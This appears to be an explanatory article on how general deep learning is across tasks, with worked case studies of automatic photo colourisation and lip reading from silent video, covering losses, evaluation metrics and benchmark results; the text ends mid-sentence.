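# The Generality of Deep Learning Across Perception and Generation Tasks

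## The three tasks and four meanings of generality

Deep learning gets a computer to perform a task by fitting a neural network, a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, to examples of that task. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers applied it to three tasks that had little in common. Leon Gatys and colleagues repainted photographs in the style of a chosen artist, Richard Zhang and colleagues coloured black-and-white photographs, and a network named LipNet turned silent video of a speaker into text. Each task already had its own hand-built methods. One common reason for calling deep learning "general" is that the same family of techniques moved into all three so quickly.

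"Generality" covers several claims of different strength. One is that engineers can use the same method on many tasks if they retrain it for each. A much stronger claim is that a single trained network can perform a task it was never trained on. People often cite evidence for the weaker claim to support the stronger one, so it helps to distinguish them before looking at any results.

### What goes in and what comes out

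Colourisation starts from a photograph with one number per pixel, its brightness. The program must add the colour, which takes two more numbers per pixel in the format common in video. Brightness alone rarely determines these numbers. A mid-grey car in a 1940s street scene may have been red, green or blue, and any of these would look believable. The original colours are therefore only one of many acceptable answers.

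In lip reading, the input is silent video and the output is text. The only right answer is what the speaker said, and scoring counts the wrong letters or words. The input is hard to interpret because "p", "b" and "m" look almost the same on the lips, and a program has to use the rest of the sentence to choose between them.

Style transfer takes two pictures, usually a photograph and a painting, and produces a third with the contents of the photograph and the colours and brushwork of the painting. The task has no right answer. If someone applies Van Gogh's style to a photograph of a modern bus stop, there is no Van Gogh painting of that scene to compare with the result. Even a before-and-after example does not fully define the task, because, as Hertzmann, Jacobs and colleagues (2001) pointed out in *Image Analogies*, infinitely many transformations are consistent with a single pair of images.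 People either judge the output by eye or devise a formula to stand in for their judgement.

These differences affect how to interpret a score. *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* (2025) compared a commercial image generator with specialist models (models designed or trained for one task) on 14 kinds of image processing and 40 datasets. The generator's pictures often looked better but scored worse on measures that compare the output with a reference image, because the generator filled in plausible detail missing from the reference. Whether the generator matched the specialists depends on whether the task has one right answer or many.

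### The hand-built methods

For colourisation, the best-known approach had a person choose the colours. In 2004 Levin, Lischinski and Weiss, in *Colorization using Optimization*, asked the user to scribble a few strokes of colour on the grey image, and spread those colours to the remaining pixels. Their premise was that neighbouring pixels of similar brightness should have similar colours. Write U(r) for one of the two colour values at pixel r. The program looks for the values that make this sum as small as possible while leaving the scribbled pixels as the user painted them:

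J(U) = Σᵣ ( U(r) − Σₛ wᵣₛ U(s) )²

The inner sum is a weighted average over the neighbours s of pixel r, and the weight wᵣₛ is large when the two pixels have similar brightness. Colour therefore spreads across a smooth cheek and stops at the edge of the face. Because the expression is quadratic, standard software can minimise it by solving a large set of linear equations. The method coloured an 83-frame clip from scribbles on seven frames. It uses no information about what objects look like, so grass turns green only if the user marks it green.

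Lip-reading researchers used quite different tools. In *Extraction of visual features for lipreading*, Matthews, Cootes and colleagues (2002) compared three ways of reducing an image of a mouth to a short list of numbers. Two fitted a model of the inner and outer lip contours to the image; one recorded the model's shape, and the other recorded both its shape and appearance. The third computed its numbers directly from pixel brightness. All three fed their numbers into a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats speech as a chain of unseen states and finds the chain most likely to have produced the measurements. The methods were tested on recognising isolated letters, a much simpler task than recognising sentences.

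Style transfer grew out of texture synthesis, which makes more of a given texture. Efros and Freeman (2001), in *Image Quilting for Texture Synthesis and Transfer*, cut square blocks from a sample, overlapped them so that adjacent blocks matched, and trimmed each seam along the path where the mismatch was smallest. If each block also had to match the brightness of a photograph at that spot, the result showed the photograph in the new texture. One example shows a man's face made of rice grains. Hertzmann and colleagues started from a pair of images, such as a photograph and a painted version of it. For each pixel of a new photograph, their program searched the pair for the pixel with the most similar surroundings and copied its painted counterpart.

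Between them, the three tasks used a linear equation solver, a contour model with a statistical model of sequences, and a search for matching patches. A researcher who had mastered one would have found little to reuse in the others. The overlap was limited to image processing and did not extend to lip reading. On the project's web page, Hertzmann and colleagues list colourisation among the uses of image analogies, along with blurring, sharpening low-resolution images and imitating oil paint. They also conceded that their method might not do any single style as well as a method tailored to it, a trade-off general methods have faced ever since.

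### The parts of deep learning

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as setting negative values to zero) and passes a new list to the next layer. For colourisation, the first layer takes in the brightness of every pixel and the last layer outputs colour values, which are meaningless if the weights are random.

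Training corrects this using a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is. In colourisation, the loss might be the distance between the predicted colours and the real ones. In lip reading, it might be large when the network assigns a low probability to the sentence the speaker actually said. Gradient descent computes, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If a lawn came out brown, millions of weights each shift slightly so that the same lawn would come out greener. The loss falls as this process is repeated over many photographs.

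This procedure isn't specific to colour or lips, so an engineer can reuse it for another task by changing the examples and the loss. It replaced a largely manual process. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of the field, describes how experts used to write separate logic for each domain to turn raw pixels or words into useful features, and how deep networks came to learn such features during training. Someone still has to choose the loss, which is most of the work in style transfer because there is no right answer to measure the output against.

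Four further ideas recur in the systems that researchers built on this base.

- Convolution is a layer design for images. A small grid of weights, say three pixels by three, slides across the whole picture and performs the same calculation at every position, like a stencil. A grid that responds to the corner of a mouth does so wherever in the frame the mouth appears.
- The transformer, which dates from 2017, splits its input into pieces: words, patches of an image, moments of sound. In each layer it updates the numbers for each piece with a weighted mix of the numbers for the others, and it computes the weighting from the pieces themselves. Where a frame could show a "p" or a "b", the mix can draw heavily on later frames that complete the word.
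- Adversarial training uses a second network in place of a fixed loss. One network produces coloured photographs. The other receives a shuffled pile of real and produced ones and outputs the probability that each is real. Training pushes the producing network towards pictures that its counterpart scores as real.
- Diffusion trains a network to remove noise. Engineers add random speckle to photographs and train the network to predict the speckle. To make a new picture, they start from nothing but speckle and take it away a little at a time. The video generator on which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, built their system works in this way, with a text description to steer the steps.

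Training a network from random weights takes a lot of data, so it is very useful to reuse networks that are already trained. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs whose most-used portion has about 1.28 million training images in a thousand categories. In 2012 a network called AlexNet beat earlier methods on it by a wide margin and set off the modern wave of deep learning. Researchers soon began using networks trained on ImageNet as starting points for other tasks. Pretraining is the first, large round of training on broad data, and fine-tuning is further training that adapts the network to a smaller, more specific dataset.

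Labels cost money because people have to write them. Self-supervision avoids this expense by taking the right answers from the data itself. A model can learn to predict a word hidden from a sentence, with the hidden word as the answer, or to colour a photograph that has been turned grey, with the original colours as the answer. Every colour photograph on the internet is therefore a free training example for colourisation.

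### Four levels of generality

The weakest claim is that the *same recipe* works across tasks, meaning that engineers use one method but train a separate set of weights from scratch for each task. Research on game-playing programs long followed this pattern. *A Generalist Agent* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's multi-purpose network Gato, notes that researchers commonly used the same architecture and settings across games but trained different weights for each one. Sameness of recipe is a matter of degree, since some parts of the method may change between tasks. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues described computer vision as still in a specialised stage, in which even the leading models need task-specific architectures.

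*Transfer* means that learning one task helps a network learn another, with less data or to a higher standard. Gato's training included many examples of a robot stacking a red block on a blue one. After fine-tuning on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, whereas a baseline trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. Adding simulated demonstrations to the fine-tuning data also helped, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

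With *joint training*, one set of weights learns many tasks and performs them all. Gato, for example, used the same 1.18 billion weights to caption images, hold simple conversations, play Atari games and control a robot arm. A generalist model is a model trained this way.

*Prompting* goes further. A user describes or shows a task in the input, and the trained model performs it with no change to its weights. The language model GPT-3 made the idea famous in 2020. In vision, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's video generator Veo 3 on 62 tasks, giving it a starting image and a written instruction for each and counting how many of twelve attempts succeeded. The tasks included colourisation and style transfer, neither of which Veo 3 was built for.

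Success at one of these levels does not establish the next, and Gato provides some of the clearest examples. Its designers left the Atari game Boxing out of pretraining and then fine-tuned the network on it. A smaller version of the network, starting from random weights, learned Boxing at least as well as any of the pretrained versions. The same recipe worked on Boxing and on the other tasks, but pretraining on those tasks did not help with Boxing. The designers guessed that the game's images look too different from the rest of the data.

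Transfer does not yield one model for all tasks, because fine-tuning alters the weights that the old abilities depend on. *Exploring the AI Obedience* (2026) reports that fine-tuning image generators to produce exact plain colours eroded their general picture-making ability. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) avoided this damage in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* by mixing a small share of vision tasks into the original training data of an image generator, Nano Banana Pro. Human raters preferred the new model's pictures to the old one's 53.5% of the time and its edits 47.8% of the time, which is close to a tie. Preserving the old abilities took a deliberate choice of training data, and if an experiment's reported results cover only the new task, readers cannot tell whether the old abilities survived.

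Sharing weights can also reduce performance. A network with Gato's architecture and size, trained only on 51 Atari games, beat the average human on 44 of them, while Gato did so on 23. Gato's designers had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time, and they thought the gap suggested that a larger network would do better.

Joint training on hundreds of tasks also does not enable a model to take on a new one from a prompt. Gato's designers wanted to show it a demonstration in the input, but an informative one was too long to fit in memory, so they fine-tuned the model instead. This was partly a limit of 2022 hardware, but *REGENT* (2024) notes that many later generalist agents could not learn from examples in their input either. In image processing, *Hidden-Shot* (2026) tested a multi-task model named Painter on four tasks outside its training, including relighting a scene and removing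 reflections, and proposed a technique to improve its results on them.

Accepting prompts does little by itself to show that a model is general. The model of Gabeur and colleagues takes written instructions and uses one set of weights throughout, but its training included the tasks on which they tested it, such as outlining objects and estimating distances. The instruction therefore selects a task the model has already practised. The results are evidence that joint training works, but they do not show whether the model can perform tasks it was not trained on.

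### Two senses of zero-shot

Much of the confusion on this last point comes from the term "zero-shot", which researchers use in two ways. Wiedemer and colleagues use it to mean that the model gets an instruction instead of any training on the task. Elsewhere it means only that the model was not trained on data from the particular benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. *Flowing from Words to Pixels* (2024) is a clear example of this narrower usage. It trained a model for 150,000 steps to estimate depth, the distance from the camera to each point in an image, then tested the model on five depth datasets it had not encountered and called the result zero-shot depth estimation.

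The narrower usage is usually called "zero-shot transfer". *Contrastive Audio-Language Learning for Music* (2022) explains that zero-shot transfer relaxes the older requirement that the target classes be completely unseen. *Segment Anything* (2023), which introduced a model for outlining objects, applied the phrase to both new datasets and new tasks. Four of its five test tasks differed substantially from the training task. A reader therefore has to check what a given model was trained on.

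The label also determines which models are compared. On Cityscapes, a benchmark in which models assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or person, the model of Gabeur and colleagues scored 69.9, the best in the zero-shot transfer group, and the latest Segment Anything model scored 65.2. A specialist trained on Cityscapes' own images scored 84.2. Both comparisons are fair, but only the one within the zero-shot group supports the claim that a generalist beats specialists.

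Even the stronger sense of zero-shot is imprecise. Wiedemer and colleagues write that, apart from removing noise, Veo 3 had no explicit training on the perception tasks they tried. But video generators learn from enormous collections of web video, which could easily include old films shown before and after colouring. One of their results suggests this kind of influence. When they asked Veo 3 to pick out the objects in a scene, it scored 0.74 with an instruction for a green background and 0.66 with one for a white background, possibly because green screens are so common in video.

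## Case study: colouring black-and-white photographs

Three groups working at the same time built networks that coloured photographs without help from a user. *Colorful Image Colorization* (Zhang, Isola and Efros, 2016) predicted a range of possible colours for each pixel and then chose one. *Learning Representations for Automatic Colorization* (Larsson, Maire and Shakhnarovich, 2016) did much the same, but started from a network already trained to recognise objects. *Let there be Color!* (Iizuka, Simo-Serra and Ishikawa, 2016) kept a simpler loss and added information about the whole scene. All three used convolution and more than a million training photographs. They differed mainly in how they handled pixels that could be several colours.

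### Lab colour and training pairs

Lab colour describes each pixel with three numbers. L is lightness, from black to white. The number a runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b runs from blue to yellow in the same way. When a and b are both zero, the pixel is grey. Lab's designers spaced the scales so that colours an equal distance apart look about equally different.

A black-and-white photograph supplies L, so the network only has to predict a and b. Combining the prediction with the original L preserves the photograph's edges and texture, even if the colours are bad. Any colour photograph can be split the same way into a training pair, with L as the input and a and b as the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet's photographs this way, without needing its labels.

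### Why squared error gives dull colours

The obvious loss is the squared distance between the predicted colour and the real one. Suppose some kind of object is red (a = +60) half the time and green (a = −60) the other half, and looks the same in grey either way. If the network predicts +60, its error is zero on the red objects and 120² = 14,400 on the green ones, an average of 7,200. If it predicts 0, its error is always 60² = 3,600. This is the lowest possible average, because the average error of a prediction p is p² + 3,600. Training therefore pushes the network towards a = 0, which is grey, even though these objects are never grey.

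Few real objects are so evenly split, but the same averaging moves every uncertain prediction towards the middle of the range. Zhang and colleagues gave this as one possible reason earlier networks produced washed-out pictures. More training data would not have fixed the problem, because grey is the answer with the least squared error.

### From colour bins to a single colour

Zhang and colleagues had their network predict probabilities instead of a single colour. They laid a grid over the possible values of a and b, with squares 10 units wide, and kept the 313 squares that contain displayable colours. For each pixel, the network outputs a probability for each square, and these add up to one. The loss is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability on the real colour's square, so it is large when that probability is small. For the red-or-green object, this loss is lowest when the network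 puts 0.5 on red and 0.5 on green, so the output shows that the object could be either colour.

A second problem is that most pixels in ordinary photographs are close to grey, because clouds, pavement, dirt and walls fill so much of the frame. Strong colours are rarer by orders of magnitude, and a network can reach a low loss while hardly ever predicting them. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each pixel a weight that depends on how common its colour is:

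w ∝ 1 / ( (1 − λ)p + λ/313 )

Here p is the share of ImageNet pixels in that colour's bin, after smoothing, and λ is ½. The λ/313 term stops the weight of a very rare colour from growing without limit. If one greyish bin held 10% of all pixels, a pixel whose colour almost never occurs would count about 32 times as much as one in that bin.

The last step turns the 313 probabilities into one colour. Taking the most probable bin gives vivid but patchy results, and in one example it left red splotches on a bus. Taking the average gives smooth results with a sepia tone, because averaging brings the original problem back. The "annealed mean" is a compromise between the two. It first sharpens the probabilities and then averages:

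f(z_q) = z_q^(1/T) / Σₖ z_k^(1/T)

The program raises each bin's probability z_q to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same and the predicted colour is their plain mean. As T approaches 0, the predicted colour approaches the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues chose T = 0.38.

If the network gives probability 0.6 to a = +60 and 0.4 to a = −60, the plain mean is 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 60 = 12, which is nearly grey. At T = 0.38 the exponent is about 2.63, which turns 0.6 into 0.261 and 0.4 into 0.090. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.744 and 0.256, and the mean is about 29, a muted but definite red.

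The sharpening only widens an existing difference between probabilities, so with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 the result is still 0. It also treats every pixel separately, so it does not make the two ends of a bus match in colour. Zhang and colleagues list failures that include colours changing across an object, confusion between red and blue, and a default sepia tone in cluttered indoor scenes.

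### The test with human judges

Zhang and colleagues wanted colours that people would believe, so they tested whether people could spot the fakes. They recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each judge saw pairs of images, one with its real colours and one recoloured by a program, for one second each, and clicked on the one they thought was fake. A session had 10 practice pairs with feedback and 40 test pairs without it. Forty people judged each method. In a tenth of the trials, the fake had colours copied from a random photograph. Judges caught these 87% of the time, so they were evidently attentive.

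A perfect colouriser would fool judges 50% of the time, since they could only guess. The full system fooled them 32% of the time. On some images it fooled more than half of the judges, often because the real photograph had a colour cast and the system's version looked more typical.

The comparison also included versions of the same network with different losses. The table shows the judges' results alongside two automatic scores. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels whose predicted colour is within a given distance of the real one, averaged over a range of distances. The last column is the same score with extra weight on rare colours.

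| Method | Judges fooled (%) | Pixel accuracy (%) | Accuracy weighted towards rare colours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel grey | not tested | 89.1 | 58.0 |
| Squared error | 21.2 | 91.2 | 64.4 |
| Colour bins, no reweighting | 25.2 | 91.6 | 65.1 |
| Colour bins with reweighting (full system) | 32.3 | 89.5 | 67.3 |
| Larsson and colleagues | 27.2 | 91.7 | 65.9 |

The second, third and fourth rows use the same network design, so the loss accounts for most of the difference between them. Reweighting fooled more judges but lowered pixel accuracy almost to that of a program that adds no colour. Its lead over Larsson and colleagues was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

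*PixColor* (2017) compared a new system with all three from 2016, using 500 images and five judges per image. The new system beat all three but fooled judges only 33.9% of the time. The earlier figure of 32% came from different judges and different images, so the small gap between the two results is a poor measure of a year's progress.

### The other two designs from 2016

Larsson and colleagues built on VGG-16, a network that others had trained to classify ImageNet photographs. For each pixel, they collected the outputs of every layer at that location, 12,417 numbers in all. Early layers respond to edges and textures and late ones to whole objects, so these numbers describe both the surface and the object it belongs to. The system used them to predict probabilities for hue (which colour) and chroma (how strong), with 32 bins for each.

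They did not reweight rare colours, but they did have to correct a problem with averaging hues. Hue runs in a circle, so when the predicted hues pointed in opposite directions, their average was unstable and left odd-coloured patches. The program faded the colour out wherever that happened. Pretraining had little effect on PSNR, a score explained below. A version that started from random weights came within 0.2 decibels of the pretrained one.

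Iizuka and colleagues used squared error, the loss that Zhang and colleagues had set out to replace. Their network had two branches. One processed small patches, and the other summarised the whole image as 256 numbers, which the network then combined with the patch information at every location. The whole-image branch was also trained to classify the scene into one of 205 labelled categories, such as abbey or volcano. The type of scene helps the network determine whether a smooth pale area is more likely to be sky or ceiling. Iizuka and colleagues could also recolour a spring scene as autumn by using the whole-image numbers from a different photograph.

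Ten people looked at about 1,500 images each and said whether each one looked natural. The median share judged natural was 92.6% for the full system, 97.7% for real photographs and 69.8% for a version without the whole-image branch. That version also lacked the scene labels, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the branch and the labels.

The program that scored 92.6% had a much easier test than Zhang and colleagues' program, which scored 32%, because judges saw one picture at a time and never had the real one beside it. The result still weakens the case that squared error was the whole problem. Knowing that a scene is indoors removes some of the uncertainty about its colours, so less colour is lost to averaging. Some uncertainty remains, and in one of the published failures a blue tent came out orange.

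### What PSNR and colourfulness measure

Judges are slow and expensive, so most later work relies on automatic scores. The most common is PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the output with the original photograph pixel by pixel. With red, green and blue values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(mean squared error),

in decibels, and higher is better. Larsson and colleagues scored 24.94 on their ImageNet test. Leaving the photographs grey scored 23.27. The gap corresponds to about a third less squared error, which is modest for the difference between a colour photograph and a grey one. The grey version does well because its lightness is already right.

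PSNR also has the averaging problem. If the program paints a blue car a convincing red, the score drops sharply, and a dull grey-brown would score higher. Larsson and colleagues warned that such scores can penalise a reasonable guess more than a jarring flaw.

The colourfulness score needs no original. It works from two differences at each pixel, red minus green (rg) and the average of red and green minus blue (yb):

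C = √(σ²_rg + σ²_yb) + 0.3 √(μ²_rg + μ²_yb)

The σ terms measure how much these differences vary across the picture, and the μ terms measure their averages. The formula doesn't depend on what the picture shows, so a vivid purple lawn can score as well as a vivid green one. Some researchers instead report the gap between the output's colourfulness and the original's, which penalises garish outputs, but the gap can be zero even when the colours are wrong.

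A third score, FID (Fréchet inception distance), compares the statistics of a set of outputs with those of a set of real photographs, and lower is better. It measures how realistic the mix of colours and patterns is across the whole set, so colouring a blue car red may not worsen the score.

*MCIQA-2K* (Zhuang, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well automatic scores agree with people. Five systems, from the 2016 network of Zhang and colleagues to recent transformers, each coloured the same 400 photographs. Sixteen people rated each of the 2,000 results from 1 to 5 for smeared colour, implausible colour and overall naturalness. The rank correlation between PSNR and naturalness was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For implausible colour it was only 0.37. SSIM, a common measure of structural similarity, had a correlation of only 0.06 with naturalness.

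Zhuang and colleagues also trained their own scoring model, which reached 0.85 on naturalness for images outside its training set. Much of that success probably comes from training on the same raters and the same five colourisers, none of which is a diffusion model. The raters saw each coloured image beside its grey version rather than the original, so they could judge whether the colours were believable but couldn't check whether they were accurate.

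### Transformers and pretrained image generators

*DDColor* (Kang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used a transformer to address smeared colour, where one object's colour bleeds into its neighbour. The network keeps 100 learned lists of numbers, called colour queries. Each query draws information from the image at three levels of detail. In examples, one query responded mainly to a dog's fur and another to the grass behind it. The network then matches the finished queries against every pixel to produce the colour channels a and b.

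DDColor's loss has four parts: the distance between the output's colours and the real ones, the distance between VGG-16's representations of the output and the original, an adversarial term and a reward for colourfulness. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, DDColor had an FID of 3.92, against 8.72 for the 2016 system of Zhang and colleagues. In a separate study, 20 people compared the results of five recent systems and chose DDColor's most often.

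One of their experiments shows that colourfulness alone is a poor measure of quality. When they removed the step that lets the queries draw on the image, colourfulness rose to 52.0, well above the 38.2 of real photographs, and FID worsened to 8.74. The full network's colourfulness was 38.3, almost the same as that of real photographs, but this is an average over the test set, so pictures that are too vivid can offset others that are too dull.

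The next group of systems started from large image generators. *In-Token Learning for High-Fidelity Image Restoration via Diffusion Transformers* (Yi and Yu, 2026) fine-tuned a diffusion model built to fill in missing parts of pictures so that it could colour grey ones. The model receives the grey photograph at every denoising step.

In results from September 2026, it beat DDColor on PSNR on a set of high-resolution photographs, 22.8 to 21.9. Its colourfulness was much lower, 29.3 against 48.9, and further from that of the originals. Cautious colour choices tend to raise PSNR, so part of its lead may come from duller colours. Yi and Yu note that neither colourfulness nor scores of general picture quality prove that a system has recovered the original colours.

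### Telling the network what colour things are

A caption might supply colour information that a grey photograph lacks. Earlier systems that accepted captions also changed other parts of the design, so nobody could tell how much the text contributed. Reissmann and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (June 2026), in *Multimodal Image Colorization*, trained two designs with and without captions and tested them on the same 745 images. One was a small network trained from scratch, and the other was Stable Diffusion 1.5, a pretrained image generator.

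Captions raised PSNR from 19.1 to 20.2 in the small network and from 19.7 to 20.8 in the large one. Colourfulness rose by 37% in the small network but didn't change significantly in the large one, which had presumably already learned the usual colours of objects, such as red for fire engines, during pretraining.

The comparison is cleaner for Stable Diffusion than for the small network, which gained about three million weights along with the captions and trained for 95 passes through the data instead of 60. The captions were also unusually helpful, because they were prompts describing the desired image and often gave away its colours, as in "blue knight". The gain is therefore good evidence that missing information limits colourisers, but weaker evidence about old photographs, whose captions seldom mention colour.

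### The dispute over historical photographs

Iizuka and colleagues proposed their system for colouring historical photographs and film archives, and showed results on early twentieth-century pictures by Lewis Hine. Zhang and colleagues tried theirs on Dorothea Lange's *Migrant Mother* and a 1936 photograph of a thylacine, now extinct. They judged the colours good, even though old photographs differ statistically from the modern ones in the training data.

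Maheshwari, Ali and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Luminance*, argue that such systems "fail by design" on much early photography. Early orthochromatic film did not respond to red light, so red objects came out too dark, and a colouriser that copies lightness from the input can't brighten them. The standard conversion to grey, 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, gives a pure red rose a brightness of 0.299. Maheshwari and colleagues imitate the old film with (G + B)/2, which gives the same rose a brightness of 0, so it stays black whatever colour the system adds.

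They tested this by running existing systems on modern photographs converted to ordinary grey and to imitation film. DDColor's FID on one benchmark worsened from 7.1 on the grey images to 10.2 on the imitation film. Their system is a fine-tuned image-editing model that produces red, green and blue directly, so it can change the brightness. It did best on most measures with the imitation film, but DDColor usually had the better FID on ordinary grey images.

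One defence of the 2016 systems is that their developers never promised the true colours. Zhang and colleagues wrote that their goal was a plausible colouring that could fool a viewer, and Iizuka and colleagues acknowledged that historical photographs have no true colour version to compare with. This defence seems fair for an illustration, but it is much weaker in an archive, where someone may consult a coloured photograph to find out what colour a uniform was.

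The newer system has the same problem, because its tests on real glass-plate photographs are also comparisons by eye, and a brighter red is still a guess. Real orthochromatic film was also more complicated than a formula that drops the red channel.

### What was specific to colour and what was generic

Many components of these systems came from other tasks. VGG-16 was an object classifier, DDColor took the idea of queries from object detection, and the generator that Yi and Yu adapted was made to fill gaps in pictures. Gradient descent and the logarithmic loss on probabilities are standard across deep learning.

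The colour-specific parts were smaller but affected the results a good deal. They include the 313 bins, the weights for rare colours, the temperature of 0.38, the fading of unstable hues, the reward for colourfulness and the imitation of old film. Each came from someone noticing a fact about colour or photography that the generic method handled badly. With the same network, changing the loss from squared error to reweighted bins raised the share of human judges fooled from 21% to 32%.

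Later systems needed less colour-specific design. Yi and Yu added little beyond a conversion to grey and the fixed prompt "colorize this grayscale input", and general image-to-image methods such as pix2pix and Palette had already coloured photographs without a loss designed for colour. These systems still had to be trained on the task. Yi and Yu used one set of weights for colouring and another for sharpening and removing noise, so their result is evidence that the same recipe works across these tasks, but not that joint training does.

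Maheshwari and colleagues also tested their image-editing model before fine-tuning it. They converted its coloured pictures back to grey and compared them with the inputs, on a scale where 1 means identical. The untuned model scored about 0.36 because it tended to change what was in the picture, while the fine-tuned versions scored between 0.81 and 0.88. Fine-tuning used fewer than 35,000 photographs, and the weights trained amounted to 0.5% of the model's total.

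## Case study: reading lips from silent video

Lip reading from silent video is difficult because video of a face leaves out much of what distinguishes one word from another. It avoids the averaging problem that left coloured photographs dull, because the system has to produce one particular sentence. In 2016, two groups at Oxford and Google DeepMind trained networks to transcribe whole sentences from silent video, one using recordings with a vocabulary of 51 words and the other using broadcast television. Both reported fewer errors than human lip readers, and error rates have fallen a lot since. Researchers still disagree about how much of that success comes from reading the lips and how much from predicting which words are likely.

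### What the lips leave out

A phoneme is the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another, such as the first sound in "pat" or "bat". A viseme is a group of phonemes that look alike on the face. The sounds "p", "b" and "m" form one viseme because they differ in what the vocal cords and nose do, which a camera can't see. The sounds "t", "d" and "n" form another. In *LipNet*, Assael, Shillingford and colleagues (2016) sorted about 40 English phonemes into 12 visemes.

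Context has to distinguish words that look the same on the lips. *Towards MOOCs for Lipreading* (2022), a paper on teaching lip-reading, gives the example of a lip reader who chooses "mat" over "bat" and "pat" because a cat is sitting on it. A program can do this with a language model, which assigns probabilities to sequences of words.

### Word error rate

Researchers score a transcript by counting the smallest number of changes that would turn it into what the speaker said. A change can substitute a word (S), restore a deleted one (D) or remove an inserted one (I). They divide the total by the number of words spoken, N:

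word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the speaker said "place the blue box here" and the system wrote "place a blue fox". The system substituted "a" for "the" and "fox" for "box", and it missed "here". That makes three errors in five words, an error rate of 60%.

A system that writes nothing has a word error rate of exactly 100%, and one that adds enough extra words has a higher rate. Every mistake counts equally, so writing "fox" for "box" raises the rate as much as writing "helicopter" would.

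### LipNet and the alignment problem

LipNet takes a three-second clip of 75 frames, cropped to the speaker's mouth. Three convolutional layers first slide grids of weights across the picture and through time, so a grid can respond to parting lips as well as open ones. A recurrent network then steps through the frames in order, carrying forward a list of numbers that summarises the frames so far. A second recurrent network does the same in reverse, so the output at each frame can depend on the whole clip. That output is a probability for each letter, for a space and for a "blank".

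Training this network requires a way to compare 75 outputs with a sentence of perhaps 25 characters, and nobody had labeled which frames belong to which letter. Assael and colleagues used a loss from speech recognition called CTC (connectionist temporal classification), which doesn't need such labels. CTC turns a string of per-frame symbols into text by merging adjacent repeats and then deleting blanks. If "_" is the blank, five three-frame strings become "ab": aab, abb, _ab, a_b and ab_. The probability of "ab" is the sum of their probabilities.

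Suppose the network outputs these probabilities:

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The string aab has probability 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126. The other four have 0.168, 0.063, 0.126 and 0.048, so the total for "ab" is 0.531. The loss is the negative logarithm of this total, about 0.63. Training lowers the loss by raising the total, whichever of the five alignments gains the most. The blank also makes double letters possible, because without a blank between them, the two e's in "bee" would merge.

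LipNet's word error rate was 4.8% on clips from speakers who also appeared in the training data and 11.4% on clips from four speakers it had not encountered. Three hearing-impaired students who could lip-read averaged 47.7% on clips of those same four speakers, so 11.4% is the fairer comparison. When Assael and colleagues replaced the video convolutions with ones that treat each frame separately, the error on new speakers rose to 26.7%. Removing the language model instead raised it only to 13.6%. Most of LipNet's remaining confusions were between phonemes in the same viseme, meaning they look alike on the lips, as one would expect of a system that was using the lips.

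### What a fixed grammar could not show

All of these clips came from GRID, a collection in which 34 people each read 1,000 sentences of the form "set blue by A four please". Every sentence has a command, a colour, a preposition, a letter, a digit and an adverb, in that order. Four of the six positions have only four possible words, so someone who knew the grammar and guessed at random would get 19% of the words right. Results on GRID therefore couldn't show whether LipNet would work with an open vocabulary, natural speech or a moving head.

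A later result suggests that a model's GRID score is a poor guide to its accuracy on other video. In 2018, a team that included LipNet's two lead authors retrained LipNet's design on YouTube clips, and the best version got 89.8% of words wrong.

By contrast, *AVSRBench* (2026) tested three systems trained on natural speech but not on GRID, and they did poorly on its simple sentences. From video alone, their error rates were 66.5%, 83.8% and 116.4%. One system transcribed "place blue in b 7 please" as "but it's blue and pizzaval bees". Specialists trained on GRID have reached error rates as low as 2.3%, according to *NAVIR* (2026), because they have learned its grammar, which differs from that of ordinary English.

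### From television to YouTube

Chung, Senior and colleagues (2016) moved to natural speech in *Lip Reading Sentences in the Wild*. They collected about 118,000 sentences from BBC news and discussion programmes, with a vocabulary of 17,428 words, and used the subtitles as the correct transcripts. The test sentences came from programmes broadcast after those in the training set.

The network outputs one character at a time. At each step it weights the video frames by relevance, a method called attention, and also uses the characters it has already produced. It can therefore learn which letters and words tend to follow one another, whereas CTC treats the output at each frame as independent of the others.

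A network trained on full sentences from the start had an error rate of 76.5%. Starting with single words and gradually lengthening the examples cut this to 61.1%, and two further changes to training and decoding brought it to 50.2%. After brief fine-tuning on GRID, the same network had an error rate of 3.0% on that dataset, lower than LipNet's.

For *Large-Scale Visual Speech Recognition*, Shillingford, Assael and colleagues (2018) gathered a much larger dataset, with 3,886 hours of YouTube clips and a vocabulary of 127,055 words. Their network outputs phonemes, and a separate program then searches for a likely sequence of words using a pronunciation dictionary and a language model.

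The network outputs phonemes because using CTC with letters has a flaw. "Fare" and "fair" sound the same, so the video may not show which was said. If each is right half the time, the third letter is "r" or "i" and the fourth is "e" or "r". Because CTC treats the positions independently, it gives a quarter of the probability to each of "fare", "fair", "faie" and "farr", so half the probability goes to non-words. Both real words have the same phonemes, so outputting phonemes avoids the problem and leaves the spelling to the language model.

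This system reached 40.9%. Other designs trained on the same clips did far worse:
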